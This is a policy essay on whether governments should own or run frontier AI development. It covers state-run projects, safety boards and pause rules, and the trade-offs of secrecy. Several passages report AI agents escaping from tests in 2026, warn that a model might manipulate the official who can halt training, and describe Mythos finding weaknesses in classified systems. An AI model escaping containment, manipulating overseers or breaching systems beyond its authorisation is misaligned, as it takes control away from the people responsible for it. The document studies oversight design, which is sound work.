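| Form | What the government gets | Could it stop a training run? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy and purchasing | Influence as a funder or customer | No, but it can withhold money | The Genesis Mission |
| Equity stake | A share of the profits, sometimes votes | Only with a majority or a special veto | Intel, 2025 |
| Direction of private laboratories | The power to give orders to private companies | Yes, if the law allows the order | Defence contractors |
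| National project | A laboratory that it owns or runs | Yes | The Manhattan Project |
| Joint international project | A share in the decisions | Yes, if enough members agree | CERN, in physics |

If a government only buys AI services from a company or holds a few of its shares, the company still chooses what to train, so the project isn't state-run.

A government that buys from a company can come to direct it. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes how tightly the US government controls defence contractors such as Lockheed Martin without owning them. The government is their main customer, decides who may see classified information, stations its own staff in their factories and can make them fill its orders first. AI companies sell mostly to businesses and the public, so they have less to fear from losing a government contract.

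The Defense Production Act might give the president a stronger source of power. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the Act lets a president control the distribution of materials and services needed for national defence. Reserving the country's large chip clusters for one project would in practice ban frontier training outside that project, even if every AI company stayed in private hands. Whether a president could do this without Congress or the courts stepping in is contested.

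The Trump administration has not tried. In October 2026 it created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate its dealings with AI companies, days after six companies had signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. Nothing the administration has released lets the group enforce the accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*

The US government has shown more interest in shares. In 2025 it put $8.9 billion into Intel for about 9.9% of the company and no seat on its board. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Trump has since said he "might" take stakes in the two companies. OpenAI has reportedly discussed offering 5%, which would be worth $70 billion at the $1.4 trillion valuation it is seeking. A safety rule that cut OpenAI's value by a fifth would then cost the government $14 billion,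 which gives officials a reason not to make the rule.

Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, would reduce this conflict by putting the shares in a separate public fund with few or no votes. But a fund without votes can't stop a training run. A *golden share* would work better because it lets a government veto decisions that put public safety at risk, without having to share in the profits. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, lists golden shares among the ideas now gaining attention.

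### The Genesis Mission

People often cite the Genesis Mission as America's Manhattan Project for AI. President Trump invited the comparison in the order that launched it on 24 November 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition" to the wartime project.

The order instead directs the Department of Energy to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers with the government's scientific data, train models for particular sciences, and build AI agents that can test hypotheses and automate research. The work covers fields including fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors. The director, Darío Gil, complains that people focus too much on the AI, which is meant to serve science and engineering, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*.

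The government directs some AI development through Genesis, but not frontier development. Scientists get access to frontier models through a "Model Access Gateway", which FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* describes, and the mission's partners include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The order does not take over any private laboratory or limit what one may train. Its vetting requirement covers users of the platform, not the companies' other customers. The mission does not close the field to outsiders either, since the department announced awards in July 2026 to teams from 342 institutions.

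The Genesis Mission's budget is also too small for a takeover. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking* reports that federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion and companies $2.5 billion, partly in computing and model access. A Senate committee has recommended about $468 million for the current fiscal year. Anthropic alone has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, a figure cited in Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. That averages about $52 billion a year, more than a hundred times the Senate figure.

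Adam Tooze, an economic historian, objects to the comparison in a column whose Arabic version is titled *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("AI Is Not the New Manhattan Project"). The wartime project was the model of state-funded science run by experts, which he says the Trump administration strongly opposes. The leading figures in AI are businesspeople with large conflicts of interest. A real Manhattan Project for AI would therefore have to reverse a decades-long shift of research from government to companies, which Genesis does not attempt.

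### The case for a national project

The best-known case for state-run development is *The Project* (2024), part of a long series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He forecast that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as humans at every cognitive task. It might look like a joint venture between the government, the AI laboratories and the cloud companies, with a core team of a few hundred researchers in a secure building. Once the most dangerous period had passed, companies would develop civilian uses, much as Boeing built bombers for the military and then a passenger jet.

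The forecast still has time to come true. However, Aschenbrenner's essay predicted that officials in Washington would grow sombre and frightened around 2026 or 2027. President Trump has instead repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

The US-China commission recommended its Manhattan Project-like programme in November 2024, a few months after the essay. It specifically proposed long-term contracts and money for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the highest priority for their supplies under defence procurement rules. These measures are milder than the programme's name suggests, because they would leave the companies in charge.

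Both proposals aim to win a race at least as much as to make AI safe. Aschenbrenner wants America to win partly so that it has time to be careful and can then stop other countries from building superintelligence. The commission's recommendation treats being first as the goal. A project can pursue both winning and safety while it is well ahead, but its managers have to choose between the two once a rival gets close.

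### What a lead can buy

The safety case for state control starts with competition between companies. A company that stops to fix a problem may lose customers and investors to one that doesn't. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's safety policy let the company lower its safeguards if a less careful developer was overtaking it. If one project replaced all the American companies, it could set a single rule for when to stop, and no domestic rival would profit from ignoring it. The project could also give up some of America's lead over China to proceed more cautiously.

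How much a national project would help depends on how hard alignment is. Suppose a company is one month ahead of its nearest American competitor, and the country is twelve months ahead of China. If making the next model safe takes two weeks, a responsible company can do it without a national project. If it takes six months, only a national project would have enough time. If it takes ten years, neither would. The project therefore changes the outcome only if the work takes between one and twelve months. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company is six months behind, which would narrow the range to between one and six months.

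Nobody knows how long it would take to learn to build advanced AI safely. Hastings-Woodhouse quotes Anthropic's view that doing so could be anywhere from very easy to impossible. Scher and colleagues expect it to take decades, in which case a national project would mostly determine which country builds the uncontrollable system. People who think a few careful months would be enough have a much better reason to support a national project. Changing the owner doesn't solve alignment in either case, although researchers in a merged laboratory could share safety results that companies now keep from each other.

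A national project might also shorten the time available by making China hurry. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, mathematically models an AI race in which each team can go faster by skimping on safety. In the model, adding teams or increasing the hostility between them can make a disaster more likely. Merging five American companies would reduce the number of teams, but if China saw the merged project as a weapon aimed at it, the hostility between the two remaining teams might grow enough to cancel the benefit. In his 2025 paper, Bostrom expects rivals to have stronger reasons to build their own AGI if America nationalises development than if they can invest in American companies. One national laboratory would also be a more obvious target for sabotage.

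Supporters can reply that the race has already begun, and that keeping American laboratories in private hands would not make China slow down. That is probably true, but a government project might still change how China behaves. Aschenbrenner also proposes offering other countries a share of the peaceful benefits, and a promise that America would not use superintelligence to attack them, if they give up their own projects. A small country might accept, but China would have to trust a permanently superior rival, which Goldstein and Salib think it will never do.

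*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this way of talking is itself dangerous because leaders who treat AI as a matter of national survival find it harder to consider a pause or cooperation. The essay faults Aschenbrenner for neglecting the possibility of a pause and being too pessimistic about cooperation. The evidence from 2026 is mixed, since Trump refuses to slow down but has opened talks with Xi.

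Thomas Larsen and his fellow forecasters at the AI Futures Project reject the idea that having fewer developers is safer. In AI 2040's *Plan A*, they imagine the world delaying superintelligence until 2040, publishing all AI research and letting dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. The international delay removes most of the pressure to race, which makes having many developers less dangerous. Without the delay, publishing everything would probably just speed up the developers who are behind.

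### Security, staff and speed

The claim that a state can guard the work better has the most support. Hastings-Woodhouse cites RAND's finding that companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing model weights unless their government helps. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Edouard and Jeremie Harris go further and call it almost certain that China has already penetrated every leading American laboratory. Aschenbrenner proposes that intelligence agencies vet and monitor the researchers, that the researchers work in sealed rooms, and that the state physically protect the data centres.

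These arguments support government protection rather than government ownership. The United States already requires private firms that build fighter jets to obtain clearances and follow security rules, and it could require the same of AI companies. Ownership has an advantage only if the companies refuse to cooperate or the rules are too slow. The Harrises themselves warn that a national project would be hard to set up and secure.

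Governments may also be too slow to run an AI project. Aschenbrenner, who would rather trust the state than a start-up, admits he has no confidence that a government project would be competent. He recalls that Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb in 1939, that the physicist Enrico Fermi then waited months for a $6,000 grant, and that the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. If America leads China in AI by a year, a similar delay would be more than twice as long as that lead.

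Genesis is a more recent and slightly more favourable example. The department showed its platform in July 2026, about a month before the order's deadline, though in a recorded video and after several delays. One of the harder problems was letting users from different institutions log in with a single account. Gil says a lack of money is holding the mission back, and both chambers of Congress have rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office.

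Ordinary federal pay scales also stop at around $200,000 a year, far below what leading AI researchers earn. A project could avoid this limit by keeping researchers on company payrolls. The Manhattan Project did much the same. The University of California ran Los Alamos, and the chemical company DuPont built the plutonium plant at Hanford. But Mint points out that the government of the 1940s understood exactly what science it was dealing with. If officials now depended on company staff to tell them whether a model was safe, state control of the project would be mostly nominal.

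### Rules for a central project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AGI development, and asks how to make it less dangerous if it does. The paper announces four priorities for the project's leaders but sets out three:

- *Assess how hard alignment is*, by tracking problems such as deception and whether the cures still work on larger models.
- *Keep the option of stopping*, so that leaders can give up racing if the evidence turns bad.
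- *Plan for the end*, including what America would do with its advantage and how it would respond to a rival's threats.

Seven safety features would put these priorities into practice.

| Feature | What it is meant to prevent | How outsiders could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and dissent channels | Leaders learning of a danger too late | Whistleblower law |
| Pause protocols | Training continuing while staff seek permission to stop | Little, once the project has begun |
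| A board with binding powers | Officials pressing on without evidence of safety | An act of Congress, backed by its control of the money |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Managers judging their own work too kindly | An inspector general who reports to Congress |
| A geopolitics division | Racing a rival who is further behind than people think, or meeting a crisis without a plan | Congressional hearings, mostly in private |
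| A verification project | Being unable to agree a halt because nobody can check it | A separate budget |
| A plan for automated research | AI doing research faster than people can supervise it | The board |

The last column is a judgement about American institutions, and Hastings-Woodhouse does not make it.

**Reporting and dissent.** Technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever a model showed an ability on a list of dangerous ones, and each time the project increased its *effective compute* (computation adjusted for better algorithms) by a set factor. If effective compute grew a hundredfold, reporting at every doubling would produce six reports, while reporting at every sixfold increase would produce only two. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have used these two factors in their own policies. Urgent warnings would go straight to the president, through a channel like the one American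 intelligence agencies have used since 1959. In its first year, that channel cut the delivery time for critical intelligence from nine and a half hours to under one. Staff who disagreed with a decision could have it reviewed by a panel outside their chain of command, and could stay anonymous by having someone else argue their case.

Any technical employee could halt a training run by contacting one designated official, just as any worker at a Toyota plant can stop the production line. That official would not interact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. A long pause would need approval from higher up, which would limit the damage a saboteur could do. The president could also order a halt.

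A board of technical experts would vote at four kinds of checkpoint: before training, after the first stage of training, before the project used the model for its own work, and before it gave the model more access to data or systems. At each one, the team would have to present a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is below a set limit. Nuclear reactor designers already have to show that a large meltdown is likely less than once in 10,000 years, but nobody can yet calculate such a figure for an advanced AI model.

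**Audit and intelligence.** One team would look for flaws in the safety work, and another would estimate the chance of catastrophe, with no say in whether to proceed. The geopolitics division would also be separate from the builders, who might exaggerate Chinese progress to justify going faster. Several Manhattan Project scientists later concluded that they had taken too many risks because they had overestimated the German effort.

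**Verification.** A national laboratory would work on tools for verifying a treaty. It would need less secrecy than the main project and could cooperate with other countries, as American and Soviet scientists did in 1988 when they jointly tested ways of monitoring nuclear explosions. The laboratory is the only feature that would directly help a government move from a national project to an international halt.

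The project would limit how much its own AI models could speed up its research. If AI made research 30 times faster, a group that needed five people to review its results might need 150 to review them as carefully.

### What a government could be held to

Congress could write most of these features into law, but it could not guarantee that a president would respect them. Hastings-Woodhouse models the board on two nuclear bodies. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has up to five Senate-confirmed members, no more than three of them from one party, but the Department of Energy may reject its recommendations. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can make binding rules. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed one of its members, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause. He had removed about 17 inspectors general at once that January, and a judge later ruled the removals illegal but did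 not reinstate them.

Control over funding is probably the strongest restraint. Congress could refuse to pay for each larger training run until the board had voted for it, and a project that needs tens of billions of dollars a year could not easily hide the expense. This restraint weakens as better algorithms make dangerous runs cheaper. Open-mindedness and sound judgment are even harder to enforce, because no court can order an official to keep an open mind about stopping or tell a board that its estimate of the danger is too low.

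The rules also conflict with the usual reason for having a project, which is to beat China. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a convincing safety case for models much more capable than today's, and concludes that obeying the rules would in effect delay AGI until scientists can. The project would then spend much of its time waiting while China carried on, and few presidents would accept that for long unless China had agreed to wait too. A project that obeyed strong safety rules would therefore probably need a treaty. Letting the project ignore the rules would remove most of the reason to think it safer than the companies.

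### Joint projects and a widely owned company

A laboratory run jointly by several governments might avoid the race between states. Most proposals follow one of three models, and Bostrom suggests a company as an alternative.

| Model | Who decides | Does it stop rival projects? |
|---|---|---|
| CERN | Member governments, with one vote each | No |
| Intelsat | Member governments, with votes partly by investment | No |
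| Multinational consortium | Member governments | Yes, through a moratorium on everyone else |
| Bostrom's company | Shareholders, under the host government's rules | Not by itself |

CERN shows that governments can jointly build machines that none of them would pay for alone. But its founding convention bars it from military work and requires it to make its results generally available. Doing the same with the weights of a dangerous model would be reckless. Bostrom doubts that an AI laboratory with staff from all over the world could keep its secrets or keep up with companies.

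Intelsat, the organisation that built a global satellite network from the 1960s, gave countries a financial return and votes roughly in line with how much they invested and used the system. The United States had a reason to join because it dominated the organisation at first and gave up influence gradually. Such a bargain is more realistic for AI than equal votes. However, the Soviet Union stayed outside and set up a rival network, Intersputnik. That did no harm, but a rival superintelligence project would restart the race.

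Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis addressed the problem of rivals directly in their 2023 proposal for a Multinational AGI Consortium. The consortium would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban such work everywhere else and share the benefits, though companies could still build specialised systems. The idea resembles the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946. The consortium would need everything that a halt treaty needs, plus a laboratory that rival governments could run together, and Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis set aside the question of whether governments would agree to it. But it would combine a treaty with a state-run project without the conflict that a secret national laboratory would create.

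Bostrom thinks such schemes would take too long to set up. He would instead leave AGI development to one or more companies whose shares people and governments worldwide could buy, with any one country perhaps limited to 20%. The host government would set safety rules and could halt development until the company met them, but would promise not to seize the company. Wealthy and powerful people in many countries would then have a personal interest in the company's success, and rivals would have less reason to race or sabotage it.

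One of Bostrom's arguments is about fairness. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 if one person owns everything. If only Americans, who are 4.2% of the world's people, owned a national project, and they owned it equally, the coefficient would be about 0.96. Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership. The difference is small, and it concerns who profits. The company model would give a billionaire in Paris more influence and a poor American less than a national project would, but this would not make training runs safer.

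The promise not to seize the company is also hard to reconcile with the power to stop it. Investors would see a ten-year safety halt as close to confiscation and would lobby against it, with the support of the company's many influential shareholders. Bostrom's paper suggests a mechanism that could help. Several countries would each hold a cryptographic key, and the company's data centres would stop unless enough of those countries kept sending signed messages. Bostrom intends this to deter the American government from seizing the company, but the same keys could also enforce an agreed pause and might restrain a national project.

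### The nationalisation debate of 2026

The public debate over who should own AI sharpened after Anthropic withheld Mythos in April and AI agents escaped from tests that summer. In *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, argues that a technology its own builders compare to nuclear material should be publicly owned. He suggests that Anthropic sell itself to the European Union, which he trusts to take regulation seriously.

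Daalder calls the idea of Europe buying Anthropic outlandish, and the price alone makes it so. Anthropic hopes to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion, roughly ten times the EU's yearly budget. The US government can block foreign purchases of sensitive companies, and it would be very unlikely to approve this one months after barring foreigners from Anthropic's best models. Even if the sale went through, OpenAI, Google and Chinese developers would still be racing, and if European ownership slowed Anthropic down, the race would have one fewer careful competitor.

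Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, is angrier about the owners. He objects that a bill Anthropic supports would let regulators block a model only above a threshold of about 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. He treats this threshold for emergency powers as permission to kill, but companies can still face lawsuits for smaller harms. His complaint that the public can't see inside the laboratories is stronger, because outsiders can't tell whether the companies' warnings of extinction are sincere or a sales pitch. Nationalization would fix this only if the government let outsiders look inside.

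In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes nationalising AI in any form, whether "hard" (outright ownership) or "soft" (equity stakes or profit-sharing). His opposition extends to Senator Sanders's proposal that the public own half of the big AI companies. He argues that markets reveal what works because many firms can try things and fail, whereas officials would have to pick the firms and technical methods to support. He would rely on broad taxes and general regulation instead.

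This is a good argument against having the government run ordinary AI products, where firms can learn from each other's failures. It is much weaker for a system that might escape control, because a failure might leave no one alive to learn from it. Thierer's preference for general rules is still reasonable, since a licensing law could cover every developer, including those a government had not bought. The *Common Dreams* article calls for such a law, with an authority that can halt development before it becomes too dangerous.

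Kalash thinks the debate has overlooked that nationalisation has already begun in America, India and elsewhere. On his definition, it begins with subsidies, government contracts, export controls and small shareholdings. That definition is too broad to be much use in assessing safety, as none of these governments directs what a frontier laboratory trains. But Kalash is right to worry about how gradual involvement might end. About 80% of Anthropic's reported computing commitments, or more than $400 billion, are non-cancellable. If a company with obligations on that scale failed, the government might rescue it and end up owning a frontier laboratory during a financial crisis, with no board or pause rule in place.

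## What secrecy protects and what it costs

A government that owned a frontier laboratory, whether it had rescued or built it, would have to decide how much to tell everyone else. The argument's sixth premise is that secrecy would do more good than harm.

### Five things a project can hide

People often argue about secrecy as if a project were either open or closed, but a laboratory can hide five separate things.

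| What is secret | Who does not know | Harm this can prevent | Correction it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the project exists | The public, most legislators, other states | Sabotage, and rivals starting projects in reply | Debate about whether to have the project at all |
| What its systems can do | Rivals, criminals, the public | Attackers learning what is possible | Defenders preparing, and governments noticing a new danger |
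| The weights | Everyone except a few staff | Thieves running the model without its safeguards | Outside study of how the model works inside |
| The methods | Rivals and other researchers | Others building an equal model | Other scientists finding flaws in the training |
| Failures and safety findings | The public, other developers, sometimes the project's own overseers | Criminals copying an attack before anyone repairs the flaw | Others avoiding the same failure, or a decision to stop |

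Hiding the weights does the least damage to safety. It stops outside researchers from examining the model's inner workings, but a project could restore most of that access by letting a few of them work on its own computers. Hiding failures does the most damage, because other developers may repeat them and overseers may approve a training run they would otherwise have stopped.

A project can guard its weights closely and still publish its failures. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed in 2026 that their models had escaped from tests, and the disclosures did not help anyone copy a model. In aviation, investigators have for decades published why engines failed, while manufacturers have kept their processes for making turbine blades secret.

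Some failure reports, such as one that describes a working jailbreak, are dangerous for a while. Security researchers already handle this by telling the developer privately, then publishing once the flaw is repaired or a fixed period has passed, often 90 days. The temporary danger justifies delaying a report, and perhaps leaving out some details, but not keeping it secret permanently.

### The case for secrecy

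Anyone who wants to restrict a dangerous model should also want its weights kept secret. Otherwise a thief could give the model to the people the restriction was meant to exclude, while honest users still would not have it.

Theft can also defeat a careful project. If a less scrupulous rival copies the model's weights, the project loses the lead it meant to use for testing, and its managers must either release a model they don't trust or fall behind.

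Published methods spread quickly too. Once Google researchers had described the transformer in June 2017, Google could not take the idea back, and OpenAI used it in its first GPT model a year later.

Physicists had an early success in withholding a method. In 1940 Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that very pure graphite could help sustain a nuclear chain reaction. German physicists tested less pure graphite, concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this slowed the German programme, but withholding the measurements did the Americans almost no harm and may have helped them a great deal.

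There is also a case for hiding what a model can do. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that early access to new models gives the government a head start in cyberattack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway. A head start for defenders is useful for the same reason Project Glasswing was, but a government that uses the time to prepare its own attacks has a motive to leave the flaws it finds unrepaired.

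### Whether the secrets would hold

RAND researchers have described five levels of security for AI weights. The lowest stops amateur hackers, and the highest, SL5, is meant to stop the best spy agencies, which can put more than a thousand people to work on a target for years. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes how such an agency might simultaneously attack the network, try to recruit staff, tamper with hardware on its way to the site, and study the building's power use and radio emissions for clues to the model's design.

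The project would use defences familiar from intelligence work. It would put its computers in a sealed building with no outside connection, ban phones, and require two authorised people to approve any sensitive step. It would also vet everyone, which can take months or years. By one count, nearly half of the best AI researchers come from China, so strict vetting might exclude many of the people the project most needs. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, replies that only small groups need to work under such conditions, because most laboratory staff never need to read the full model's weights.

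Model weights should be easier to keep secret than training methods, partly because the files are so large. If engineers limit all outgoing traffic to ten kilobytes a second, sending out a one-terabyte model takes more than three years. A page describing a training method takes less than a second to send, and an engineer can also memorize it. The traffic limit protects the weights only if guards also stop people from carrying out a drive.

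Using the model makes it harder to protect. Nevo knows of no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody can extract its weights or other sensitive information. Rivals can also copy some of the model's abilities by distillation. A government could avoid both problems by keeping the model on a sealed network for a few hundred officials, but civilians would then get very little benefit from it.

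The security record of government networks is not reassuring either. On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He said the information came from General Joshua Rudd, the head of the National Security Agency (NSA). AP's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) gives a narrower account from an unnamed official, who said that Mythos had identified certain weaknesses within hours during an authorised test, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA declined to comment.

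Even the narrower account is evidence against the assumption that weights are safe once the state has them. But it doesn't show that a foreign agency could have done the same, because authorised testers may have had access that a spy would first have to gain. A new, single-purpose building should also be easier to defend than a whole government's many networks. The CIA breach that AP (2026) reported in November is weaker evidence because the system held no classified material.

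Vetting users does not fully solve the problem. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber official, says in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* that hackers already buy American identities to reach restricted models. They can then use a model without having its weights, which is enough for many crimes.

### Kokotajlo's argument against secret training

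Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, made the best-known case against secrecy in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He was writing mainly about companies that keep their strongest systems to themselves, with a few officials in the know. His argument has three premises:

1. *Leaders will prolong the secrecy.* Once a project has AI that can do its research, announcing this could cause public alarm and make competitors hurry. Each month of silence also gives the leaders a stronger system.
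2. *Only a few dozen people will understand the situation.* Most employees will know their own part of the work, and only a small group will know what the newest system can do and which warnings it has produced.
3. *Errors will go unchallenged.* That small group will decide which dangers are real and which safeguards cost too much, and nobody outside it will know enough to object.

He concludes that a secret project is more likely to lose control of its AI. He also fears the power such a group would hold if it kept control.

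The first premise is plausible but not certain. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos but announced what it could do, which is nearly the opposite of what Kokotajlo predicts. However, a company has customers and investors to impress, while a state project has neither, and its managers can cite national security to avoid answering questions. The premise is therefore probably more reliable for a government than for the companies Kokotajlo had in mind.

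The second premise depends on how a project divides its work. As AI takes over more of the research, fewer people need to know the full situation, and leaders may reduce that number further to prevent leaks. Suppose each person who knows has a 0.1% chance of leaking in a year and a 2% chance of noticing a particular fatal error.

| People who know | Chance of at least one leak in a year | Chance that somebody notices the error |
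|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3% | 45% |
| 300 | 26% | 99.8% |
| 3,000 | 95% | Nearly 100% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why security officers want fewer people to have access and safety researchers want more. They also illustrate the benefit of controlling access to the weights and the safety findings separately. A project that gave 30 people access to the weights and 300 people the full safety findings would have a 3% chance of losing the weights to an insider and a 99.8% chance of somebody noticing the error.

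The table overstates how likely small groups are to notice a flaw, because it is based on each person looking independently. Thirty people who trained together, report to one director and have spent years on the same method may all overlook the same flaw. If one of them does notice it, that person must still persuade the director.

That difficulty exists even without secrecy. In October 2026 three researchers said that OpenAI had fired them, and wrote that fear and unclear rules were hindering safety work, according to KSL's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*. They could make these claims in public, whereas someone fired from a classified project for the same reason could face prison for describing the dispute.

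### Whether cleared reviewers could replace the public

Supporters of a secret project can accept most of this and answer that scrutiny doesn't have to be public. Outside scientists with security clearances could examine the work, and legislators could question the project's managers in closed sessions.

Scientists with security clearances have sometimes corrected official assumptions. JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists, advises the American government on secret technical questions. In 2006 it reviewed the weapons laboratories' research on ageing plutonium and concluded that the cores of most American warheads would last at least a century, about twice as long as earlier estimates. This weakened the argument for a large new factory to make replacements. The reviewers saw the classified data but didn't work for the laboratories, and they published a summary that Congress could use.

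An AI project would have to let reviewers in much more often. JASON could take months because plutonium ages slowly. David Robinson, who until recently helped lead OpenAI's safety team, told KSL that new generations of models now arrive weeks apart. A panel that visited twice a year would mostly review systems the project had already replaced, so reviewers would need permanent access and the power to delay a training run.

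Governments can also withdraw the access. The June directive locked out everyone who was foreign, including Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the most experienced outside testers. The American testing centre has fared poorly too. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that the centre, renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent director. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

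A reviewer who reports to the project's owner is a poor substitute for an independent one, even if being closer to the president brings the centre more money and influence, as some people told AP it could.

Legislators have a different weakness. They may learn the truth and be unable to use it. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence at a public hearing whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. The director said it did not, at least not wittingly. Wyden sat on the intelligence committee and knew this was wrong, but secrecy rules kept him from explaining why. The public found out three months later because Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked classified documents. Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records two years later.

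So the reply to Kokotajlo depends on demanding conditions. The third premise would be much less convincing if somebody other than the project's leaders chose the reviewers, the reviewers could see the failures for themselves, and Congress had to hear from the reviewers before funding the next training run. The premise would still apply to any mistake that reviewers and builders shared.

### What the Manhattan Project hid, and from whom

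The Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, most of whom did not know what they were making. The War Department hid the project's cost, about $2 billion by the end of 1945, among other military spending. Officials told seven congressional leaders about the bomb in 1944 to get the money approved, and almost everyone else in Congress voted for the money without knowing its purpose.

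As a senator, Harry Truman came close to finding out about the atomic bomb project. In 1943 his committee on waste in war spending began asking about the huge plant at Hanford. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, asked him to leave the matter alone, and he did. Truman became vice president in January 1945 and still heard nothing of substance about the project. He got his first full briefing on 25 April, 13 days after Roosevelt's death made him president and about 15 weeks before he used the bomb.

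Secrecy kept the project from Truman, who would have to decide how to use the bomb, until his briefing, but it did not keep out Soviet intelligence. The Soviets had a report on British bomb research in 1941, more than three years before Truman was briefed. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked at Los Alamos, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, about six weeks before the Americans tested it. The first Soviet bomb, in 1949, was nearly a copy of it.

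Secrecy can itself reveal that a project exists. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the leading American researchers had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet effort. An AI laboratory whose best-known scientists suddenly stopped publishing would attract the same attention.

The secrecy still achieved something. Germany and Japan apparently learned little, and the Soviet Union needed four years after the war to build its own bomb, even though spying probably saved it a year or two. But building a bomb from stolen drawings takes reactors and refineries, whereas somebody who steals a model's weights can use them the same day, so most of the delay between theft and use would disappear.

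Secrecy also prolonged a mistaken belief. Many of the scientists joined because they thought they were racing Hitler, but in mid-1942 German leaders had decided against a full-scale bomb programme. In November 1944, Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb and no prospect of one soon. German secrecy and the confusion of war explain most of the error, but American secrecy then limited who learned of it. The physicist Joseph Rotblat learned late in 1944 that the Germans had given up, and left Los Alamos. He agreed to tell his colleagues that his reasons were purely personal.

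A modern project would face the same danger if it judged Chinese progress only by classified estimates that few people could check. The separate geopolitics division that Hastings-Woodhouse recommends would help only if people outside it could question its conclusions.

Richard Feynman, then a young physicist on the project, later told a story about a more immediate safety failure. Workers at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did not know how much enriched material could start a chain reaction if they stored it together, because the Army had kept the physics from them. Emilio Segrè, a visiting scientist, saw that the way they stored it was dangerous. Robert Oppenheimer sent Feynman to explain the problem and told him to say that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless its staff knew the facts. The Army relented, and the plant changed its procedures.

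Kokotajlo and his critics could both cite this story. The secrecy nearly caused an accident, and Segrè, a cleared outsider with the standing to complain, prevented it without telling the public anything. But he noticed the problem only because he happened to visit.

### The unpublished framework of August 2026

The United States has secret rules for private AI projects, though it has no secret national project. On 4 August 2026 White House officials met companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia to go over the framework required by the June executive order, and told them they would not publish it. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described the plans as secret safety measures and reported that lawmakers had attacked the administration's approach as "ad-hoc". *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that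 the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

Even those companies know the rules imperfectly. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that officials did not let them scan or photograph the document, so they are essentially relying on memory. The document contains no process for telling the public about incidents that advanced models cause before release. In the European Union, by comparison, developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to regulators.

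There are good reasons to keep part of this secret. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the executive order classifies the tests of cyberattack ability and the threshold at which a model is covered. If the tests were public, a developer could train a model to pass them, and an enemy could learn what American agencies consider possible. But the order does not classify the framework, which is supposed to cover matters including confidentiality, security and the choice of trusted partners. Publishing those rules would reveal no weights or methods.

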